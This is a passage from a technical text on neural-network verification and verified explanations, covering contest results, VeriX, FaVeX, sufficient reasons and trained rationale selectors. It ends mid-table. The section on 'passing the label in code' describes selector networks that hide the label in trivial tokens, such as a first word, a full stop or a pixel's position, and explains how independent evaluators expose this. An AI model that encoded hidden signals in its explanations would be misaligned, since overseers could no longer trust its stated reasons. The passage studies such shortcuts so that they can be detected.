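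In a large network, the gaps between the straight lines and the real neurons add up, and often no choice of slopes is good enough to prove that the margin is positive. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, which in the example would be x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In the first case a equals x, and the margin is 0.5x + 0.2. In the second a is 0, and the margin is −0.5x + 0.2. Both are at least 0.2, without any approximation. This method, called branch and bound, splits on a neuron, computes new bounds for each part, discards the parts where the margin is certainly positive, and splits the rest again.

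Splitting on n neurons can create 2ⁿ parts, so the method depends on discarding large parts early. It is complete in principle for ReLU networks, because once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier can find its lowest margin exactly. In practice, the verifier often runs out of time and returns "unknown".

One entry in the 2026 contest, SuperSimple, deliberately left out the splitting, which gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs a standard attack to look for adversarial examples, then tries bound propagation once. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 adversarial examples and 544 proofs in the main part of the contest, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so part of the difference is due to computing power. Still, a simple attack finds most of the adversarial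 examples that any entry finds, and the extra effort mainly yields more proofs.

### The contests of 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 contest. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

Results differ widely between kinds of network, which these totals don't show. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN on six sets of problems. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues.

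| Problems | Weights per network | Year | Proved | Adversarial example found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 2025 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Generated road scenes | 0.5 to 68 million | 2026 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 2026 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 2025 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 2026 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
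| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 2025 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2025 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its problems are to settle. VGG16, the largest network listed in either year, has the same design as the ImageNet network that Huang and colleagues could search only in part, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on it. Some of those problems let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 values change. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many weights, yet more than a third of their problems remained open. The contest had filtered out the easy ones. The size of the region matters, as does the number of inputs that may vary. Only five inputs may vary for the generated road scenes, even though one of those networks has 68 million weights.

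The most sobering results are for traffic signs, where the networks are up to 96% accurate on German signs, but α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 43 of 45 problems and proved invariance in none. Nine of the 45 problems used the smallest region, which apparently lets each colour value change by one step out of 255. At least seven of those nine must have had an adversarial example.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One of them, trained for changes of up to 2/255, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the label is both correct and invariant for 66.0%. A wider version labels 85.4% correctly, but the share with a proof falls to 60.3%, and for 14% of images the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds. A network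 of the first design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels only 57.2% correctly, and the share with a proof is 35.5%.

The networks in these problem sets are all much smaller than the language models that explain their own answers. A model with 8 billion weights is almost 60 times the size of VGG16. It is also much less clear what the region around a sentence should be than the region around an image. One set of problems in the contest deals with text, but its networks have about 4,000 weights each and classify lists of 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence.

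The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. In 2025 the contest included 50 problems with deliberately hidden adversarial examples. The winner found all 50, but two other verifiers, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported proofs of invariance for 12 and 18 of these problems, and those proofs must be wrong. On the small photographs with 100 classes, the tool NNV reported invariance for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 29, so they contradicted each other on at least 19. This may be because NNV includes a method for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

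Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. Kaulen and colleagues found adversarial examples that changed the label on one machine but not on another. The organisers tightened the rules for 2026 and would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a proof of invariance leaves out

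The condition N(y) = N(x) does not mention the correct label, so a network that labels every image "speed limit 30" counts as safe at every input and for every region. The network trained for changes of up to 8/255 mislabels 43% of its test images. If a verifier proves invariance for one of these, it has proved that the mistake persists throughout the region. Engineers can avoid this by counting only images that the network labels correctly, as in the percentages above, but this requires the correct label, which they don't have for a sign that a car is just approaching.

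The region can also omit the changes that matter. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it lies well outside a region in which each pixel may change by at most 2/255. Snow on the sign or a branch in front of it also lies outside the region. A proof for the small region is still correct, but it doesn't apply to any of these changes.

Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic regions. The indoor objects in the table come from a project on movements of a robot's camera, but its regions cover only movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set of problems uses a second network to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit, so the proof covers only the slants this network can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting. For text, the contest uses the smallest box of numbers that contains a sentence and a set of automatically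 generated rephrasings. The box can leave out rephrasings that the program didn't generate, and it probably includes many points that correspond to no sentence.

Making the region larger is not a general solution. A large enough region will include images that should get a different label, as the square around (3.59, 1.11) may have done, and then a label change is no longer an error.

Finally, each proof covers only one input and those close to it. A car's camera delivers many images a second, while the contest allowed 100 seconds for each small photograph. In practice, engineers would verify a sample of images in advance, which would give only a probability, rather than a proof, that the decision on the next image is safe.

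### Four combinations

Faithful justifications and invariant labels may not go together, though it seems reasonable to expect a classifier that decides for good reasons and reports them correctly to be stable, and to expect a stable classifier to have good reasons.

Two simple classifiers show that neither follows. One measures the average redness of the middle of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs "stop sign" if it is above 0.5. The other does the same with the average greyness of a strip below the middle, where the pole usually is. Both come with a sentence generator that has learned to write "because the sign is red". Within the region, redness and greyness can change by up to 0.02 at every pixel, so either average can change by up to 0.02.

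| What the classifier measures | Value for this image | Lowest value in the region | Justification "because the sign is red" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 0.60 | 0.58 | faithful | invariant |
| Redness | 0.51 | 0.49 | faithful | not invariant |
| Greyness of the pole | 0.60 | 0.58 | unfaithful | invariant |
| Greyness of the pole | 0.51 | 0.49 | unfaithful | not invariant |

The faithfulness of the justification depends on what the classifier measures, while the invariance of the label depends on how far the measured value is from the threshold. These are independent, so the justification can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the label is invariant.

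When the redness classifier is given a bright new stop sign, its justification is faithful and its label is invariant. A label can have both properties and still be wrong. A red advertisement would also be labelled a stop sign, with the same faithful justification and an equally valid proof of invariance.

With a faded sign, the redness classifier gives a faithful justification for a label that is not invariant. The colour did decide the label, but so narrowly that slightly duller light would change it. The justification is the same as for the new sign, so a reader can't tell from it that the label could easily change. If the justification included the measured redness and the threshold, it would at least show how close the decision was.

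The pole classifier with a clearly visible pole is probably the most misleading case. The classifier would miss a stop sign mounted on a wall, and would label any sign on a grey pole "stop sign". Yet an engineer has two apparently independent reasons for confidence, because the sentence fits the picture and the verifier has proved that the label is invariant. Neither reveals the fault, because the sentence describes the wrong feature and the region does not include removing the pole.

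If the pole is hard to make out, the justification is unfaithful and the label is not invariant. This case is easier to detect because the verifier will find an adversarial example, which may lead the engineer to investigate what the classifier responds to.

The two kinds of test also conflict to some extent. If a verifier has proved that no change within the region can alter the label, a faithfulness test that relies on changed labels has to use larger changes, such as recolouring the whole sign.

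But a verifier can't choose the region, and a faithful justification can help the engineer do so. If the justification had been "because there is a grey pole", the engineer would have known to add images without a pole to the region, and the verifier would have found that the label changes.

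## Explanations that are themselves claims of invariance

The justification "because there is a grey pole" could help an engineer choose a better region, but a verifier can't check that sentence. Suppose the justification for "stop sign" is instead a set of pixels, with the claim that the label won't change as long as those pixels don't. That is a claim of invariance, and a verifier can prove it or find an image that refutes it.

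### Three kinds of sufficient reason

Researchers call such a set of features a sufficient reason. A feature is a single input, such as a pixel or a patient's age. Whether a set is sufficient depends on how the features outside it are allowed to change. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* distinguishes three kinds of sufficient reason.

For a baseline sufficient reason, one replaces the remaining features with fixed values, such as black pixels, and checks that the label is still the same. This takes a single run of the network but covers only one altered input. For a probabilistic sufficient reason, one draws the remaining features at random from a stated distribution, and the label has to stay the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. A robust sufficient reason has to preserve the label for every combination of values within a distance d of the original ones. In symbols, a set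 S is a robust sufficient reason for the label of x if

N(y) = N(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ d and yᵢ = xᵢ for each i in S

This is Huang and colleagues' safety condition with some features held fixed, so an engineer can check it with an ordinary verifier by setting the lower and upper limits of each feature in S to its value in x. If S is empty, the check is the usual test for invariance. If S contains every feature, x is the only input left in the region, so S trivially suffices.

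The full set of features explains nothing, so researchers look for small sufficient sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. The same input can have several minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest. If the label were invariant throughout the region, the empty set would be sufficient, so a non-empty minimal set means that the decision is not safe for that region.

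In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues introduced such sets for neural networks under the name "abductive explanations", and let the remaining features take any value. Their networks distinguished two handwritten digits and had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues limited the changes to a neighbourhood of the input, for networks that classify text. In most of their experiments, each word could be replaced only by one from a short list of similar words. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied the bounded version to images, where every pixel varies continuously.

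### A worked example

Suppose a classifier measures three features of a road sign, each on a scale from 0 to 1: its redness r, how octagonal it is (o), and its brightness t. It computes

score = 4r + 2o + t − 3

and outputs "stop sign" if the score is positive. A bright red octagon has the values (1, 1, 1) and a score of 4.

If each feature may change by up to 0.5, the worst case is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a score of 0.5. The label is invariant, so the empty set suffices. If each feature may change by up to 0.85, all three can fall to 0.15, and the label can change. The table gives the lowest possible score when some features stay at 1.

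| Features held fixed | Lowest score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.95 | no |
| brightness | −1.10 | no |
| octagon shape | −0.25 | no |
| octagon shape and brightness | 0.60 | yes |
| redness | 1.45 | yes |

There are two minimal sets, {r} and {o, t}. The usual search starts with every feature fixed and tries to release them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if releasing it would allow the label to change. If the search tries brightness first, then shape, it can release both and ends with {r}. If it tries redness first, it can release it because the score stays at 0.6 or above, but it can then release neither of the others and ends with {o, t}.

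The sentence "because it is an octagon" is true of this sign, but {o} is not a robust sufficient reason. A perfect octagon with redness and brightness of 0.15 scores −0.25 and loses the label.

The weaker kinds of sufficient reason can miss this. With a baseline of 0.25 for redness and brightness, the score is 0.25, so {o} passes. If redness and brightness vary uniformly between 0.15 and 1, the octagon keeps its label in about 98.9% of cases, so {o} also passes as a probabilistic reason at the 95% level. Someone who tries 100 random variants has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure.

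### VeriX

Wu and colleagues' program, VeriX, applies the same one-at-a-time search to images. It starts with an empty set B of released pixels. For each pixel in turn, a verifier checks whether the label is invariant when that pixel and those in B may change by up to ε while all the others stay fixed. If the verifier proves that it is, the pixel joins B. Otherwise, the pixel joins the explanation, A, and stays fixed.

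If the verifier is sound, A is a robust sufficient reason, because the last successful check covered exactly the pixels in the final B. If the verifier is also complete, A is minimal. A pixel then enters A only when the verifier finds an image with a different label that changes only that pixel and pixels already in B. B can only grow after that, so the same image still shows at the end that the pixel cannot be removed from A. If the verifier is incomplete, a pixel can also enter A because a check was inconclusive. A is still sufficient in that case, but it may be larger than necessary.

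The order in which VeriX considers the pixels matters, as in the example. VeriX measures how much the network's confidence drops when each pixel is blanked or inverted, and starts with the pixels that lower it least. The table compares this order with a random one. It also compares VeriX with LIME and Anchors, which give no guarantee. Anchors, a later method by the researchers who developed LIME, divides an image into segments and uses sampling to find a few that almost always preserve the label.

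| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Traffic signs: pixels | Traffic signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 | 383.5 | 814 |
| VeriX, incomplete verifier | 330.8 | 106 | 385.2 | 858 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 | 557.7 | 26 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 | 452.9 | 8 |

VeriX's explanations cover about a quarter of a digit image (784 pixels) and a third of a traffic sign image (1,024 pixels). The allowed change in pixel values was 5% of the full range for digits and only 0.5% for signs. Both networks were small. The digit classifier had two hidden layers of ten neurons each and was 92% accurate, and the sign classifier distinguished only ten kinds of sign.

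Wu and colleagues then tested the Anchors explanations by keeping the chosen segments and replacing the rest of the image with parts of other images. They did this 1,000 times for each of 100 explanations per dataset. Only 37% of the digit explanations and 15% of the sign explanations preserved the label every time. The network classified one "keep right" sign with a new background as a "yield" sign, with 99.92% confidence. However, the comparison with VeriX is uneven, because replacing the background is a far larger change than the 5% or 0.5% that VeriX's guarantee covers. VeriX's own explanations might well fail the same test.

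*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by judging Anchors by the same definition of sufficiency it used for its own method. Anchors' sets were sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small photographs. Anchors evidently falls well short of robust sufficiency even when the changes are limited, although it wasn't designed to meet that standard.

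VeriX's explanations can also show what a network relies on. For handwritten digits, they include many dark pixels away from the pen strokes, because the network distinguishes a 2 from a 0 or a 3 partly by the absence of ink in certain places. For every pixel in A, a complete verifier also supplies an image in which changing that pixel along with released pixels produces another label, so a user can see which alternative the pixel helps to exclude.

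In a more practical test, Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, a program crops and shrinks it to 27 × 54 grey pixels, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A controller uses the estimate to correct the aircraft's position. Because the output is a number, VeriX requires the estimate to change by no more than a chosen amount, rather than requiring the label to stay the same.

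With pixel changes of up to 5%, the explanations mostly covered the centreline and the outline of a more distant line, as an engineer would hope. Some also covered an area at the bottom of the picture with no line in it, probably because the network uses the absence of a line there as evidence. The proof doesn't justify Wu and colleagues' suggestion that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, would therefore not compromise taxiing. Weather affects the whole picture, including the pixels that the proof holds fixed. A non-empty minimal explanation also means that some change of up to 5% pushes the estimate out of bounds. Moreover, the proof concerns the network's own estimate, which was wrong by 0.82 metres on average.

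### The smallest set

VeriX runs one verification per pixel and finds a minimal set, but a much smaller one may exist. Finding the smallest set is harder because releasing one pixel can block the release of others. In the worked example, redness can be released at first, but this later prevents the release of both other features. Checking every set is infeasible for a 784-pixel image, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of pixels.

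Complexity theory suggests that no method can avoid this in general. The problem is to decide whether *there is* a set of at most k features such that, *for every* allowed change to the others, the label stays the same. Problems of this form, with one "there is" followed by one "for every", make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 proof that for general neural networks this problem is as hard as any in the class, which makes it Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Under standard assumptions, even with a verifier that answered every query instantly, solving it would take exponentially many queries in the worst case.

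The worst case depends on networks that can combine features in arbitrary ways. A neural additive model can't, because it has a separate small network for each feature and simply adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smallest set is easy to find for a neural additive model. The classifier in the worked example is additive, so it can illustrate the method. With changes of up to 0.85, releasing redness can lower the score by 3.4, releasing shape by 1.7 and releasing brightness by 0.85. The original score is 4, so the total loss has to stay below 4. The method releases features in order, starting with the one that can lower the score least. It can release brightness and shape, for a total loss of 2.55, but not redness as well, so the smallest set is {r}.

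This always works for additive models, because the k features with the smallest losses have the smallest total loss of any k features. If that total is too large, so is the total for any other choice. In a real model the losses aren't known in advance, so the program uses a verifier to narrow down the lowest output of each small network until it can sort the features. It then uses binary search on the sorted list to find how many it can release.

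On breast cancer data, the smallest sets averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to compute. A search that tests features one at a time in order of sensitivity, as in VeriX, produced sets averaging 16.3 features and took 637 seconds. The advantage was smaller on two credit datasets. On one, the smallest sets were almost the same size as those from the one-at-a-time search (3.8 features) but took a third of the time. On the other, they had 5.6 features instead of 9.5 but took somewhat longer.

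Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verification with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On the first credit collection, this reduced the time from 133 seconds to 5 and the average explanation from 3.8 features to 2.7. However, most of these shorter explanations were false, since only 31% of the feature sets were sufficient on that collection and 25% on the other. The small networks' curves evidently dip between the samples.

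Purely additive models can't represent, for example, a symptom that is alarming only in old patients. Refaeli and colleagues add terms that depend on several features together, and prove that finding the smallest set then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if each term involves at most a fixed number of features. They offer two ways around this.

One approach is to hold explanations to a stricter test than ordinary sufficiency. Suppose the score is the sum of two terms that both depend on feature 2, and features 1 and 3 are fixed. If feature 2 is 0, the terms are −2 and 3. If it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The sum is 1 either way, so features 1 and 3 suffice. The stricter test uses the worst value of feature 2 for each term separately, which gives −2 − 2 = −4, so it rejects the set. The test is too cautious here, because no input has feature 2 at both values at once, but it never accepts an insufficient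 set. It also allows the program to analyse each term separately.

The other way is to restrict the model so that its features fall into small groups with no interactions between groups. The program can then treat each group as a single term and find the smallest set under the ordinary definition.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine tabular datasets, with changes of up to 0.1. In the restricted models, their sets were smaller on average on all nine datasets than those from two one-at-a-time searches. On one credit dataset, their sets contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62%, and took 12 minutes to find instead of about 50. The stricter test, which rejects some valid sets, gave the smallest sets on only four of the nine datasets, as one might expect.

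### Larger networks

For ordinary networks, most researchers settle for a minimal set and try to find it faster. Bassan and colleagues (2025) do this by shrinking the network. Their program merges neurons that behave alike within the region and tracks the resulting error, so the smaller network outputs a range for each label that always contains the original network's score. A set of pixels that suffices for the smaller network therefore suffices for the original.

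A check that fails on the small network might still pass on the original, because the ranges may be too wide. When a check fails, the program runs the image that caused the failure through the original network. If the label changes there too, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The final set of pixels is the same as without shrinking, but the average time fell by 41% for digits, 36% for small photographs and 56% for traffic signs, where it went from about six and a half hours per image to just under three. When the researchers stopped both methods early, the sets for digits had 204 pixels with shrinking and 409 without.

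*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) deals with cases where a verifier can't determine whether an explanation needs a pixel. On a network with 230,000 ReLU neurons, with a limit of 60 seconds per check, the verifier proved that some pixels could be left out of the explanation and ran out of time on all the rest. It found no image with a different label, so nobody could tell which of the remaining pixels mattered and which were too hard to check in time.

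Their program, FaVeX, sorts the pixels into proved, refuted and undecided. It can also let undecided pixels vary in later checks, whereas VeriX would hold them fixed. This enlarges the region, which makes it easier to find an image with a different label. The table gives averages for the large network over only three images from each collection.

| Images | Undecided pixels | Explanation (pixels) | Refuted | Undecided | Time |
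|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | held fixed | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 4 hours |
| Digits | left free | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs | held fixed | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 7.1 hours |
| Small photographs | left free | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 1.8 hours |

The explanations are almost the same size, but more than half of their pixels on the photographs, and a little under half on the digits, are now refuted instead of undecided. De Palma and colleagues regard the refuted pixels as the more important part. They point to an example in which one digit changes recognisably into another.

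However, "refuted" means less here than it does in VeriX, because a refuted pixel may not be indispensable. The image with a different label may also change any of the undecided pixels, and those changes alone might have been enough to change the label. The explanation as a whole still suffices, because the verifier proved invariance for the remaining pixels with everything in the explanation held fixed.

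FaVeX also saves time by trying to release many pixels in one check and halving the group if the check fails. Once it reaches a single pixel that it can't release, it processes the rest one by one. It looks for a new adversarial example near the input that came closest to being one in the previous check, and it can reuse the verifier's earlier case distinctions. On a traffic-sign classifier with 100 ReLU neurons, this reduced the average time from 688 seconds for a one-by-one search to 30 seconds, without changing the size of the explanation. The gains were smaller on the large networks, and De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that an hour per image is still a long time for networks that are small by practical standards.

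### Guarding against one particular error

A proof of invariance treats all wrong labels alike, but some errors are more dangerous than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a stop sign that a network might mistake for "no passing" or, much worse, for a speed limit of 60. In their program, ViTaX, the user names the label to guard against. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that label's score, then searches for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε, with the other pixels fixed, while the original label still scores higher than the named one.

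This guarantee is useful, but the list is not a sufficient reason. In a sufficient reason, the listed pixels stay fixed while the others vary. Here only the listed pixels vary, so a longer list gives a stronger guarantee. Wang and colleagues still consider shorter lists better, because a short list points to a more specific weakness.

On traffic signs, ViTaX listed 31 pixels on average and took 47 seconds, while VeriX produced sets of 765 pixels and took 1,536 seconds. The two sets mean different things, so ViTaX's explanations aren't better just because they are smaller. A ViTaX list stops at 31 pixels when the program can't extend its guarantee further down the ranking. The guarantee also rules out only a change to the named label, so changing those pixels might still change the label from "stop" to "no passing".

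Wang and colleagues tested whether the lists also worked as sufficient reasons. They kept the listed pixels and filled in the rest from images of the named label. The network switched to that label in 3% of trials with digits and 30% with traffic signs, so keeping the pixels to which a dangerous error is most sensitive does not always prevent it.

### Objections to sufficient reasons

An explanation consisting of 457 of an image's 784 pixels is hard to read, even if every pixel in it is necessary. The pixels may also be scattered across the image, particularly for fully connected digit classifiers, which use the background to rule out other digits. Such an explanation can accurately describe a network that depends on scattered evidence, but it doesn't help a driver or a doctor much. Size is less of a problem for tabular data, where a reader can take in four named features out of 30 at a glance.

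The explanation also depends on how much the other features may change. For the stop sign in the worked example, the minimal sets are:

| Largest change to each feature | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | {r}, {o}, {t} |
| 0.7 | {r}, {o} |
| 0.85 | {r}, {o, t} |
| 1 | {r} |

"Because it is an octagon" is a sufficient reason at a radius of 0.7 but not at 0.85, for the same classifier and sign, so an explanation of this kind is meaningless unless its radius is given. A developer can get shorter explanations by choosing a smaller radius, and if the radius is small enough, every explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues found an empty explanation for a handwritten 0, whose label was invariant to changes of 1%. They suggest colouring each pixel by the radius at which it first becomes part of the explanation, which gives the reader more information than any single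 set of pixels.

Non-uniqueness seems to me the more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what decided the label.

The sets {r} and {o, t} are equally valid at 0.85, and a search that releases redness first returns only shape and brightness, although redness has the largest weight in the score. De Palma and colleagues compared search orders on a small traffic-sign network and found that the average explanation contained 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 352 with their own.

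This makes it risky to draw conclusions from a feature's absence. Wu and colleagues propose using VeriX to detect bias in a network that diagnoses skin disease, by checking whether skin tone appears in the explanation. If it does, and the verifier is complete, skin tone can affect the label in combination with the released features. If it doesn't, another minimal set may still contain it, and a developer who wants to keep it out of the explanation can release it first. An engineer can learn more by fixing everything except skin tone and running the verifier once. If the label can change, skin tone belongs to every sufficient reason. If it can't, skin tone may still matter in combination with other features, as redness does at 0.85.

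A robust sufficient reason is therefore faithful in the limited sense that it correctly describes how the network behaves around this input, which the bird network's sentences may not do. But it does not describe how the network reached the label, and it can be equally true when the label is wrong.

Another objection is that the region contains unrealistic images, such as speckle patterns no camera would produce, because the verifier lets every released pixel vary independently. A pixel may belong to the explanation only because one such pattern would otherwise change the label. This makes explanations larger than necessary for realistic images, but not false, since a set that suffices for every image in the region also suffices for the realistic ones. Probabilistic reasons avoid the problem if the distribution is realistic, but they give up the guarantee against rare cases and attackers.

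The opposite problem is that the guarantee is too narrow, because it holds the listed features at their exact values. In the worked example, {r} covers only signs with a redness of exactly 1, and the next sign will have a slightly different redness. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues survey more general forms that avoid this. Their example is a small network with three inputs between 0 and 4, given the input (1, 1, 3). Fixing the first input at 1 and the third at 3 is enough to guarantee the label. A weaker condition, that the first lies between 1 and 4 and the third between 3 and 4, is also enough. The weakest condition requires only that these two inputs add up to at least 4. It covers many more inputs and shows that one can compensate for the other. Their tool, SpEXplAIn, derives conditions of this last kind from the proof of invariance.

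For the stop sign, one such condition is that redness exceeds 0.75, because 4r is then greater than 3 and the score is positive whatever the shape and brightness. This rule applies to every sign the classifier could be given, and a person can understand it and object that a red advertisement would also meet it. But the rule is readable only because redness is one of the classifier's inputs. For a network that takes in a photograph, the same method produces inequalities between pixel values.

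## Training a network to output the inputs that suffice

VeriX and FaVeX look for a sufficient reason after a network has been trained, and for a large network the search takes more than an hour per image. A network that is instead trained to output a small set of inputs with each label can do so in a fraction of a second. But training doesn't prove that the set suffices, and early work on the idea showed that a set can be enough to predict the label without explaining anything.

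### Selecting words before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two networks. The first, the selector, reads a whole beer review and picks some of its words. The second, the predictor, sees only those words and outputs a rating. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Training minimises

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected words)

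where y is the reviewer's rating and ŷ is the rating predicted from the selected words. The first term favours words that suffice for the rating, the second favours short selections, and the third favours whole phrases. As with the bird network's reward, the cost has no usable slope, so the program samples selections and makes the cheaper ones more likely.

The two networks were trained on beer reviews averaging 145 words. In 994 other reviews, people had marked the sentences about the beer's appearance, smell or palate. For the appearance rating, the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention-based network. This shows that the selected words were on the right topic, but not that they determined the rating.

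The design is appealing because unselected words never reach the predictor. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe this property as a certification that those words contributed nothing to the prediction. But the selector has read every word, and its choice can carry information.

### Passing the label in code

Suppose the selector classifies each review itself, then picks the first word if the review is negative and the last word if it is positive. From "The beer looks cloudy and its foam vanished at once," it picks "The". The predictor learns this code and gets every label right by decoding a single word. The selection is as short as possible and suffices for the prediction, but "The" doesn't explain why the review is negative. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) introduced this code as a toy example. *A Game Theoretic Approach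 to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a variant in which the selector signals one label with a comma and the other with a full stop.

Trained networks find such codes. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested a method called L2X on handwritten digits and let its selector pass only one pixel to the predictor. The predictor classified 96.0% of images correctly. The pixel's position can identify the digit even though its brightness can't, because ten digits need only ten agreed positions and the image has 784. They also proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under this kind of training selects at most one feature.

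They exposed the code with an independent evaluator, a network trained on randomly chosen subsets of pixels. It had learned how pixels relate to digits but had not been trained on L2X's selections. Given the same single pixels, it identified the digit correctly 11.4% of the time, which is close to chance.

A code can arise even if the symbol it uses is unrelated to the label in the original data. Liu and colleagues explain that the selector may at first happen to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews. The predictor then starts to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the selector for picking them from positive reviews more consistently. In one of their examples, the selector picked only a full stop to explain a positive rating.

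Their experiment with random selections is less conclusive. A predictor trained on a randomly selected 10% of each beer review reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training reviews.

One remedy is to train the predictor on random subsets of the inputs, which is how Jethani and colleagues trained their evaluator. The predictor then can't learn a code, so the selector has to find inputs that are informative in themselves. Their version, REAL-X, classified 93.8% of the digits correctly, and the independent evaluator classified 86.7% correctly from REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists compared selections from four methods on 50 chest X-rays. They gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and ranked L2X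 last, at 3.57.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead adds a third network, which predicts the label from the words left out, and trains the selector to make this network fail. Under the first-word code, the words left out contain all the real evidence, so the third network succeeds and the selector is penalized. Liu and colleagues add an attacker that selects words to push the predictor towards a wrong label, and they train the predictor to give all labels equal probability when given those words. If a full stop has come to mean "positive", the attacker can easily select one from a negative review.

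A selection can also leave out the feature that determines which other evidence is useful. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If the level of troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the most useful evidence. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate image, then omit the level from its selection. In simulated data with this structure, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, while three methods that trained the selector and predictor together selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

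### Sufficient subset training

In sufficient subset training, which Bassan, Eliav and Gur introduced in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, the network predicts the label from the whole input. It has two outputs that share their hidden layers. One gives the label, and the other gives each feature a score between 0 and 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed sufficient set S.

Each training step runs the network twice. The first pass produces a label and a set. The program then keeps the features in S, changes the others and runs the network on the result. The loss is

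L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred is the usual cross-entropy for the correct label. L_faith is the cross-entropy between the output of the second pass and the label from the first, so it rewards a set for preserving the network's own label even when that label is wrong. L_card is the sum of the scores, which keeps the set small. Without it, the network could do well on the other two terms by selecting everything. When the researchers made ξ very small, the selected share settled at about half the pixels. They suspect this half was arbitrary, left over from the random initial weights, but still enough to determine the label.

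The developer chooses between baseline, probabilistic and robust masking, each of which matches one of the three kinds of sufficient reason. Robust masking can't try every combination of values for the unselected features, so it attacks them instead. The attack starts from a random point in the region and takes ten small steps that each raise the loss, much like a repeated fast gradient sign method.

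The network could still, in principle, encode the label in its choice of pixels, at least with baseline masking. The same layers process both passes, and they could learn to recognise a label from the pattern of blacked-out pixels. Robust masking makes this harder because every pixel stays close to its original value, so the second image does not show which pixels the program held fixed.

The table compares networks trained with robust masking to two post hoc methods, Anchors and SIS. In robust masking, pixels could change by up to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. SIS searches for a small set of individual features. The sufficiency rate is the share of test images whose label stayed the same under the attack when the set was held fixed.

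| Images | Trained sets: size | Trained sets: sufficiency rate | Anchors: size | Anchors: sufficiency rate | SIS: size | SIS: sufficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
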